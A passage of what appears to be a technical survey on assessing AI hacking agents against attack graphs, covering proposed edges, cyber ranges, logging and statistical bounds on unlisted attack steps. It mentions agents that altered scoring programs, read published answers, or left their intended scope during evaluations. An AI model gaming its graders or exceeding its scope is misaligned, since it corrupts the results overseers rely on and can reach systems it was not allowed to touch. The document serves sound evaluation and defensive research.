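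Some noise paths are presumably false, because a scanner reported a flaw that the application doesn't have or because a rule lacks a precondition. Others may be real, since the annotations cover only the known solution, and an application with a planted flaw may also use an outdated library that lets an attacker in. A path can also consist of real steps that gain something other than the flag. Nothing in the path distinguishes these cases, so somebody has to try each path on the running application.

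Stevanovic and Wachter argue that limiting the rules to annotated solutions could overfit the graph to the benchmark and keep agents from exploring alternatives. This is a good reason to keep real alternatives, but nobody has counted how many of the noise paths are real.

Stevanovic and Wachter have not yet tested whether the graphs help an attacking agent. They propose comparing an agent with no graph, one with the raw scanner output, and one with the finished graph. The comparison with raw output is essential because, without it, researchers couldn't tell whether a gain came from the graph or from the scans alone.

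### Where a new step can enter

People can write a rule for a step only after they learn of it. *ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) extends MulVAL to applications made of several cooperating AI agents, such as a trip planner in which one agent picks a city, another researches it and a third writes the itinerary. The researchers wrote the rules themselves, three for an attack that plants false information in the itinerary and six for one that leaks data from an email assistant. The resulting graphs contained every attack they had demonstrated on the two applications. Because they had written the rules for those attacks, this shows that MulVAL can express them, but not that the graphs would contain an attack someone else devised.

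A model that drafts rules in advance can cover published techniques faster, but it is similarly limited by its source material. Stevanovic and Wachter's pipeline starts from attack descriptions, and they mention a system by Hou and colleagues that turns reports on past intrusions into Datalog-style rules. A model could in principle draft a rule for a step that nobody has described, but a pipeline that starts from descriptions mainly supplies missing rules of known kinds.

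An agent that adds edges as it works can record a step that no rule describes. *Thinking in Graphs* (dos Santos, 2026) connects an ordinary coding agent to Neo4j, a graph database. The agent enters each attack step with what it requires and what it yields, and a database query then looks for a path to the target. Each finding is marked "confirmed", "needs review" or "rejected", which keeps unproven claims out of the chains. The system also stores the tools' raw output with a digital fingerprint that reveals later changes. An agent can still misread unaltered output, as ARTEMIS did when it mistook a return to the login page for a successful login.

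As a demonstration, dos Santos loaded a synthetic intrusion into the database, and a query returned an eight-step path. The query is dependable because it only searches edges already in the database. The paper does not cover how reliably an agent enters the right edges or the development of new exploits.

The graph can also come from the agent's logs. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called G-CTR, in which a language model turns the log into a graph, a program uses game theory to calculate the best strategies for attacker and defender, and the agent receives a summary as guidance. In five exercises, 70% to 90% of the nodes matched those in graphs drawn by outside experts. This figure doesn't cover the edges between nodes, so it doesn't show how often the model got a step's preconditions right.

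Some of G-CTR's design choices suit its game calculation better than they suit an assessment. The program caps the graph at between 4 and 25 nodes, depending on the log's length. The cap is partly meant to prevent invented content, but it can also exclude real steps. The program also connects isolated parts of the graph to the starting point with artificial edges, so the graph may show routes that the log doesn't support. In addition, the model produces a different graph each time it reads the same log.

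In 44 attempts to exploit Shellshock, a flaw published in 2014, the success rate was 42.9% with the guidance and 20.0% without it. This difference would not be statistically significant by the usual standard even if the attempts were split equally between the two groups. The lead researchers work for the company behind the agent. Because the flaw is so old, the experiment mostly tests whether a graph keeps an agent focused, not whether it helps the agent find unlisted steps.

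*Incalmo* (2025) divides an attack between a language model, which chooses high-level steps, and a software layer, which carries them out and keeps track of machines and passwords. On a benchmark of 40 networks, leading models of the time were largely unable to complete intrusions across several machines by themselves. With this division, successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15. The model can combine steps in new ways, but a new kind of step also requires a software layer that can carry it out. If such an agent fails, the assessor has to find out whether the model failed to propose the necessary step or the software couldn't carry it out.

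Assessors can add edges from an agent's own work to a graph for later assessments, but they can't use those edges as the reference for scoring the run that produced them. The agent would get credit for every step it recorded and no penalty for those it overlooked, because the reference would omit them.

### Accepting only what a knowledge base entails

According to Stevanovic and Wachter, EntailLLM, a 2026 system by Mukherji and colleagues, analyses decompiled programs (compiled software translated back into readable code). It treats every attack path that a language model suggests as a hypothesis and allows the path to be carried out only if it follows logically from an existing knowledge base.

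If the knowledge base is correct, this filter removes every invented step. It also rejects true steps that the knowledge base lacks, which brings back the closed-world assumption. A complete search of the knowledge base would find every accepted step without the model. The model may save time by pointing to promising paths, but it can't overturn a "not reachable" result that is correct for that knowledge base.

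Stevanovic and Wachter suggest using attack graphs in a similar way, as guardrails that reduce disruptive actions by restricting an agent to paths derived from the graph. This makes sense for an authorized test on a hospital network, where an unexpected step could do harm. In an assessment of the agent's abilities, the same guardrails would prevent the behaviour the assessor wants to measure.

A looser filter could treat missing facts differently from missing rules. If the rule base has a rule for a proposed step but the fact base lacks a fact about the network that the rule needs, the assessor can send someone to check that fact instead of rejecting the step. The graph could then include a forgotten connection to a backup server, for example. An entirely new kind of step would still require a new rule.

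### False edges and missed edges

Precision is the share of accepted edges that are real, and recall is the share of real missing steps that the accepted edges include. Suppose a graph lacks 20 real steps and a model proposes 100 edges, of which 14 are real. The table compares three ways of choosing among the proposals, using invented numbers.

| Edges the assessor accepts | Accepted | Real | Precision | Recall | False edges added | Real steps still missing |
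|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All proposals | 100 | 14 | 14% | 70% | 86 | 6 |
| Those a second model finds plausible | 40 | 12 | 30% | 60% | 28 | 8 |
| Those a knowledge base entails | 5 | 5 | 100% | 25% | 0 | 15 |

False edges undermine a "reachable" verdict, especially when the route uses several of them. If 30% of proposed edges are real and errors are independent, a route with three proposed edges has only a 2.7% chance of being real. An assessor who wants to confirm a "not reachable" verdict should still add all 100 proposals, because a missed edge could overturn it. If the target stays unreachable, the 14 real steps among the proposals were not enough to reach it, but adding one of the six still missing might make it reachable.

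In practice, nobody knows how many steps an attack graph is missing. The assessor can estimate precision by testing a random sample of the proposals, but can estimate recall only on attacks that are already known. These should be ones the model is unlikely to have seen in training, or the result will partly measure what it memorized.

Testing every proposal avoids much of the trade-off. If each test takes 20 minutes and gives the right answer, checking all 100 takes about 33 hours and leaves 14 real edges and no false ones. *Antiproof* (2026) does this for software flaws. Language models write and refine detectors that aim for high recall, and the system then tries to produce a working proof that each suspected flaw can be exploited. It produced 510 such proofs on 50 widely used open-source projects. The researchers selected 100 findings for manual review and disclosure, and had received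 12 CVE identifiers for serious flaws by publication. These are flaws in single products, so an assessor would still have to show that they provide usable steps on a particular network.

### What a proposed edge needs before it counts

A model can correctly identify a step but give the wrong reason it works. *Beyond True or False* (2026) found that 30.3% of models' correct verdicts on whether code was vulnerable relied on faulty reasoning. In one example, a model correctly labeled a function vulnerable but attributed the flaw to a harmless line and described the dangerous line as good practice. If an attack graph used that explanation as a precondition, an administrator could rewrite the harmless line and the graph would show the route as closed, even though the attack would still work.

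Before a proposed edge supports a verdict, the assessor should therefore have:

- preconditions and postconditions in the graph's own vocabulary, so that the engine can combine the edge with others;
- evidence from the network itself, not only from the model, that the preconditions hold there;
- a successful attempt on a running system by an attacker who holds the listed preconditions and no other relevant access;
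- further attempts with one precondition removed each time, since a step that still works shows that the precondition was unnecessary and that the edge may be missing elsewhere;
- a check of what the attacker actually gained, because a postcondition that is too weak can hide the rest of the route, as it did in the Swedish exercise;
- a record of which model proposed the edge, when, and what evidence supports it.

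Until a proposed edge is tested, it can stay in the graph as unconfirmed. The assessor then checks whether the target is reachable with and without the unconfirmed edges. If it is reachable only with them, the assessor should first test the unconfirmed edges on the shortest routes to the target. If the target is unreachable either way, the proposed edges don't affect the result and testing them can wait.

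A second model's approval is easier to get but much weaker evidence. *ACaM* (2026), a system that looks for vulnerabilities in AI agents' code, uses a separate model call to judge whether each candidate path is real. Each call receives only one path, so one verdict can't influence the next. But if every call uses the same model, they can all make the same mistake.

*Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) gives an example of such a shared mistake. A model correctly found that a program used memory after releasing it, but misidentified where the release happened because of an outdated comment in the code. A model acting as judge relied on the same comment and missed the error. A test on the running program would not have depended on the comment.

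### When the graph and the agent have the same blind spots

If the same model proposes steps for the answer key and drives the agent, the agent's score can be much too high. Suppose a network really allows 50 steps, the model proposes 30 of them for the key, and the agent finds 30. If the two sets are identical, the agent scores 100% even though it missed 20 real steps. If what the agent finds is independent of the key, it should find about 18 of the 30 listed steps. Its score of about 60% then matches the share of real steps it found, and the assessor can see from the other 12 steps that the key is incomplete.

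Even when the same model drafts the graph and drives the agent, the agent may find steps that the graph omits, because it learns things during an intrusion that the model didn't know when it drafted the graph. In the university test, ARTEMIS found weaknesses it had previously missed after the researchers gave it hints. An error message from a server can serve as such a hint. A different agent may find the missing steps without any hint.

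Assessors can reduce the overlap by combining proposals from different developers' models with findings from human testers and incident reports. Using another developer's model helps less if both models learned from the same public accounts of attacks, because both may overlook whatever those accounts leave out.

The overlap can also mislead an assessor who uses it to estimate how many steps remain unlisted. If two independent sources each find 30 real steps and have 18 in common, a standard estimate of the total is 30 × 30 / 18 = 50. If shared blind spots raise the number in common to 27, the estimate falls to about 33, which is also the number of distinct steps on the two lists. The assessor would conclude that nothing is missing, although the network allows 17 more steps.

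## Testing agents on running systems and recording steps outside the graph

A leak probability or a language model's proposals can allow for steps missing from an attack graph, but neither shows whether an agent would find one. Testing this requires the agent to attack running software, because a simulation built from the graph contains only the steps the graph lists. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also object that what attacking agents learn in simulators with a fixed list of abstract actions does not transfer to production networks.

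### Freezing the graph and logging access

Before the first run, the assessor saves the fact base, the rule base and the tool versions, and computes every condition the agent can reach according to the graph. Otherwise, a modeller who has seen the agent's route may add the missing edge and believe it was obvious all along. The assessor also decides in advance what counts as a match between a step and an edge.

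During the run, the log should have one entry for each change in access rather than for each command, because one command may open three accounts and a single login may take 200 commands. Each entry records what the agent gained or lost, on which host, what access it used, and what evidence confirms the change.

In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that a pass or fail result alone does not show how an agent succeeded. Their examples include cybersecurity agents that found the answers to hacking challenges in online blogs. They recommend recording the agent's inputs, its actions and the responses to them, and the grader's decision. An assessor can use the inputs to check whether the agent discovered a password or received it in its instructions.

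The assessor needs to confirm the agent's account of its access independently. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai et al., 2026) tests agents on 15 web applications and 8 company-like networks. In the networks, it checks marker files on each host, with separate markers in a folder reserved for the administrator, to distinguish partial from full control. Such markers confirm what access the agent gained but not how it gained it, so the assessor also needs records from the hosts and the network.

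Those records can have gaps that nobody notices. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) reports that one machine lacked its monitoring program for the whole evaluation. In the same experiments, a defender's attempt to block an attacker also stopped the affected machine from sending alerts. An assessor can catch some of these faults by performing a known step on every host before the test and checking that the step appears in the log.

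### Matching steps to edges

A step matches an edge if the agent used the edge's preconditions and gained its postcondition in the way the edge describes. An off-graph step is a successful step that matches no edge in the frozen graph. If the agent gains more than the edge's postcondition, the assessor records the extra gain as off-graph too.

The table shows entries from several runs on an invented range that copies the payroll network.

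| Access gained | How the agent gained it | Matching edge | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the web server | the listed flaw | yes | on the graph |
| Password | a file on the web server | yes | on the graph |
| Control of the backup server | the same password, over an unrecorded connection | no | missing fact |
| Login on the file server | a published certificate abuse for which no rule exists | no | missing rule |
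| Login on the file server | an unknown flaw in the firewall | no | zero-day vulnerability |
| Password | a contractor's computer that the model leaves out | no | outside the boundary |
| Payroll file | the saved copy on the backup server | yes | on the graph |

The frozen graph already marked the payroll file as reachable through the file server. An assessor who compared only the final results would therefore conclude that the graph was right and miss the unrecorded connection to the backup server.

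To classify an off-graph step, the assessor first checks whether it used anything outside the model's boundary, then whether it relied on a flaw unknown to the vendor and the public. If neither is true, the assessor adds the correct facts about the network and reruns the engine. If the engine now derives the step, only a fact was missing. If it doesn't, and the technique is publicly known, the rule base lacks a rule. The assessor has to check for unknown flaws before rerunning the engine, because an existing rule may derive the step once someone enters the flaw as a fact, and a zero-day vulnerability would then be mistaken for a carelessly omitted fact.

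The assessor next resets the range and repeats each off-graph step with only the access it requires. This exposes false claims and steps that worked only because an earlier agent had left something behind. A step that fails on the second attempt may still be real, for instance if it depends on timing, so the assessor should report such steps separately instead of deleting them. The assessor then adds the confirmed steps to a new version of the graph and tests it with new runs.

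### Whether an unintended route counts

The automatic checker in AgentCyberRange's web tests credits only flaws on a reference list. It confirms that the attack had a real effect, such as reading a random string from the database, and then checks whether the agent attacked the listed address, so a different flaw of the same type gets no credit. The agents also found valid flaws outside the list. Some were public but unlabelled, and others were new, including one in ComfyUI, a popular program for AI image generation, that let an attacker write files outside the intended folder. Liu and colleagues confirmed the new flaws by hand and kept all findings outside the list separate from the main score. They acknowledge that their checkers may undercount alternative attack paths.

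This scoring works for comparing agents on a fixed set of flaws, but an assessor who wants to know whether a graph is complete is mainly interested in the findings outside that set.

Kirgis and colleagues discuss the objection that "a win is a win", meaning that finding an unforeseen shortcut is itself a sign of ability. They reply that a benchmark should predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, so it matters whether the agent would still succeed after a small change in the environment. The objection is right about an unlisted connection between two servers, because a real intruder could use it, but not about an agent that alters the scoring program or reads the answer in a published solution, which Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues observed. Assessors can distinguish these cases by asking whether the route would exist if the same network were in ordinary use. If so, using it should count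 as a successful intrusion. If the route exists only because of the test, the assessor should report it as a fault in the test and as evidence of how the agent behaves.

Designers often want to close unintended routes once an agent has found them. This makes later runs easier to compare, since every agent must use the planned route, but it prevents agents from showing that they can find unplanned routes, which is the ability the assessor wants to measure. It also makes comparisons with earlier runs unfair, because later agents face a harder range. The best solution is to keep both versions of the range. Agents attack the original to show what they can discover, and the repaired copy to show how well they carry out a known route. The score for the original should count every legitimate way of reaching the target, and assessors should report the number of planned steps completed separately.

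### Budget and scope

Whether an off-graph step appears can depend on the agent's budget of steps and time. An agent often tries familiar attacks first, so a short run may end before it looks for new ones. AgentCyberRange allows 150 steps for a web application and 500 for a network, and two hours for either. GPT-6 Astra needed 29 hours for its first successful browser attack. The two tasks differ greatly, but a two-hour test could not have revealed that attack. An assessor should therefore report how many off-graph steps had appeared after each quarter of the budget. If new ones were still appearing near the end, the budget was too small to show everything the agent can find.

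The information given to an agent also affects the result. In AgentCyberRange's web tests, telling agents which addresses were vulnerable raised success rates by up to 22 percentage points. To find unmodelled edges, the assessor should not show the agent the attack graph, because it could steer the agent towards the listed routes.

The agent also needs limits that hold even if it does not follow its instructions, since agents have left the intended scope in several evaluations. The range should have no route to outside systems except through a gateway where the assessor controls and records all traffic. If the assessment covers attacks through suppliers, the assessor can place imitation suppliers inside the range.

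### Ranges that build themselves

Repeating such tests on many networks requires many ranges, and AISI spent five months building just one, Zero Energy. RangeFactory, which Jiang and colleagues presented in August 2026, builds ranges automatically from separate vulnerable programs.

First, an AI agent attacks each program separately, and another agent tests what a successful attack allows, such as running commands or reading files. RangeFactory records the preconditions and only the postconditions that these tests confirm, so each record is effectively an edge in an attack graph. A composing agent then links three edges across three network layers, so that each attack supplies what the next one needs. Finally, an agent with instructions for the individual attacks tries the whole chain on running machines, and a separate checker confirms that the chain reaches three hidden objectives in order.

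| Stage | Examined | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Attack single programs | 257 programs | 239 |
| Link the attacks into chains | 23,789 proposals | 1,840 |
| Attack the complete range | 1,840 ranges | 1,148 |

The resulting collection, RangeBench, has 1,148 ranges, with each of 287 attack chains appearing in four networks of about 7 to 50 visible machines. In an audit of 150 accepted ranges, 146 preserved the original behaviour of the flaw, and 142 matched the recorded preconditions and postconditions.

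The last row of the table is a rare large test of "reachable" verdicts. All 1,840 ranges had a consistent route on paper, but validation produced no working attack for 38% of them. In a closer study of 200 ranges, 190 passed the checks that machines and services were working. The agent completed only 89 attacks on the first attempt and another 31 after a diagnosis of the failure. A missing tool or a blocked return connection can break a chain even when each step's postconditions meet the next step's preconditions.

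Some of the rejected ranges have a working route. A stronger model, Kimi-K3, retried 150 of them and completed 12, so Jiang and colleagues do not call the rejected ranges invalid.

Jiang and colleagues state that a successful attack on the intended path shows that the path works, but does not rule out other valid chains. The software and background machines in a range may offer further routes, and the score might not reveal their use. Complete success requires all three objectives in order, so an agent that reached the last machine without taking the second would not get full credit. An agent that took a machine through an unplanned flaw might get the same score as one that used the planned flaw. An assessor could search for steps outside the graph in the project's 5,541 attack logs, which are labelled by how far each attack progressed.

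RangeFactory could also test "not reachable" verdicts. The composing agent rejected 21,949 proposals because some precondition seemed to be missing. Researchers could build a random sample of these, and if an agent completed one, the records would have to lack an edge or contain a wrong one. Jiang and colleagues made a similar comparison, in which 4% of 200 randomly assembled chains worked, but the composing agent might have accepted the ones that worked.

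The RangeBench benchmark mostly measures how well agents carry out known steps. When the instructions named the vulnerable services and their published flaws, success rates ranged from 23.5% for GPT-5.6-Luna to 55.7% for Kimi-K3. When they gave only an entry address and an objective, the rates fell to between 4.5% and 15.4%. Each run was limited to one hour. On the largest networks, the median time was 60 minutes for one of the four models and almost 64 for another, including some delay outside the agent's own time. Many of the failures on those networks may therefore reflect the time limit.

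### When no run leaves the graph

Suppose an assessor plans 40 independent runs and finds no off-graph step in any of them. The true rate need not be zero. If each run has probability p of containing such a step, the probability of seeing none in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 40 runs, the bound is 7.2%.

| Runs without an off-graph step | 95% upper bound on the rate per run |
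|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

A rate of 7.2% matters for an agent that is cheap to run, because 20 more runs would have a 78% chance of producing at least one off-graph step.

The bound covers only steps that the log records. If the log captures the off-graph step in only 80% of the runs that contain one, the bound on the true rate rises to 9%. The runs must also be independent, so the assessor has to reset the range and prevent the agent from carrying notes over between runs. Forty runs on one range don't show how often the agent would leave the graph on a different network. Jiang and colleagues similarly treat their 1,148 ranges as 287 independent groups, because each group contains four versions of the same chain.

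### Estimating the chance of something new

When off-graph steps do appear, the assessor needs to know whether further runs are likely to reveal more. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, compares software testing to a survey of species in a forest. If many species have turned up only once, the survey has probably missed others. The Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed, puts the chance that the next observation belongs to an unseen type at

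f₁ / n,

where f₁ is the number of types seen exactly once and n is the number of observations.

To apply it, the assessor has to decide when two steps are the same type. A practical rule is to count them as the same type if a single addition to the graph would cover both. In the invented log below, each of 40 runs counts as one observation, classified by its first off-graph step.

| First off-graph step | Runs |
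|---|---|
| None | 12 |
| Reused password on the backup server | 13 |
| Management service open to the web server | 7 |
| Shared folder that anyone can change | 3 |
| Login token in a log file | 2 |
| Three other types, one run each | 3 |

Three types appear once, so the estimate is 3/40, or 7.5%. If that chance stayed the same, the assessor would expect to wait about 13 runs for the next new type. Böhme also describes Chao1, a formula that estimates a lower limit on the number of unseen types, here about four. The two results are compatible because each missing type may be rare.

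Counting only the first off-graph step in each run avoids treating related steps as independent. An agent that takes over a management server may gain six further kinds of access within minutes, and counting all six would exaggerate the evidence. But counting only the first misses any step that usually comes later in a run. The assessor can instead list every type of off-graph step in each run, then divide the number of types that occur in only one run by the number of runs. The result approximates how many new types the next run will add.

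AgentCyberRange has real data of this form, although for listed flaws. In three attempts at the web tasks, GPT-5.5 found 31 flaws, 17 of them in at least two attempts and 14 in only one. Each attempt therefore found, on average, almost five flaws that the other two missed. A fourth attempt would probably have found several more.

If no off-graph step has occurred, classifying runs by such steps gives a Good–Turing estimate of zero, which is too optimistic. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that a tester who has seen no errors can still get an upper bound from the estimate by classifying tests more finely, such as by the path each one takes through the program. An unseen error must lie on an unseen path, so it can't be more likely than an unseen path. An assessor can likewise classify runs by their routes through the network. If six of 40 runs each took a route that no other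 run took, the estimated chance of an unseen route is 15%, and the chance of a new off-graph step should be no higher. Unlike the 7.2% bound, this figure has no confidence level.

Both methods assume that the assessor fixed the number of runs in advance. An assessor who checks the estimate after every run and stops as soon as it looks low will tend to stop when it is too low by chance. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, solve this problem for new kinds of failure, and an assessor can count a new type of off-graph step as a new kind of failure. After each test, they compute a new upper bound on the probability of such a failure. All the bounds hold together with the chosen confidence, so the tester can stop at any time.

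For each possible rate u, their method follows an imaginary gambler who bets that new failures are rarer than u. Each test multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + λ(u − x), where λ is the size of the bet and x is 1 for a new failure and 0 otherwise. With u = 0.1 and λ = 1, a test without a new failure increases the money by 10%, while a new failure reduces it by 90%. If the gambler becomes very rich, a rate as high as u is implausible. The full method averages over many bet sizes and starting times, since the true rate falls as testers discover more failures. On logs of real coding agents, it gave tighter bounds than a simple Good–Turing method corrected for repeated checks.

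No statistical method can extend these results to steps the agent would never try. Böhme points out that the estimates hold only for the tested program and the inputs the testing tool can generate. New runs are needed for a different agent, a larger budget or a changed network.

Even within one test, a discovery can change what happens next. In one of Böhme's examples, an automated testing tool had covered 70.5% of a program's code after ten minutes. The forecast for five minutes later was 71.7%, but the tool reached 83.3% because it had used its earlier discoveries to direct its search. An agent's first successful login on a new machine can have a similar effect.

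Estimates from small samples are also imprecise. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) cites a guarantee that, for N independent samples, the true chance of an unseen type exceeds its expected value by more than ε with probability at most exp(−Nε²). With 40 runs, this bound is 5% when ε is 27 percentage points. Reducing ε to five points at the same bound takes about 1,200 runs. The guarantee covers every possible distribution of types, so the actual error may be much smaller, but an assessor should not present 7.5% as a precise figure.

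### Wording the finding

Suppose the frozen graph of the payroll network shows no route to the backup server, and an agent never took an off-graph step in 40 planned runs on a copy of the network. The graph supports some claims and the runs support others, but an assessor might be tempted to make several claims that neither supports.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| No sequence of edges in this version of the graph gives control of the backup server | the graph |
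| The agent took no detected off-graph step in 40 runs | the runs |
| With 95% confidence, the agent takes a detectable off-graph step in at most 7.2% of runs on this range with this budget | the runs, if they were independent |
| The agent cannot reach the backup server | neither |
| A newer agent, or the same one with more time, would also stay on the graph | neither |
| The real payroll network has no unlisted route | neither |

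The written finding should give the graph's version and date, the agent and its software, the budget, the instructions, the number of runs, and any differences between the range and the real network. It should say that the agent "did not reach" the server rather than "could not reach" it, because the second wording also makes a claim about runs that nobody has carried out.

If the agent takes control of the backup server and the assessor can reproduce the step, one run is enough to show that the graph was wrong about the range. The same step will work on the real network only if its preconditions hold there, which the assessor has to check separately. A single success also gives only a rough estimate of how often the agent would repeat it. For example, one success in 40 runs is a rate of 2.5%, with a 95% Wilson interval from 0.4% to 12.9%.
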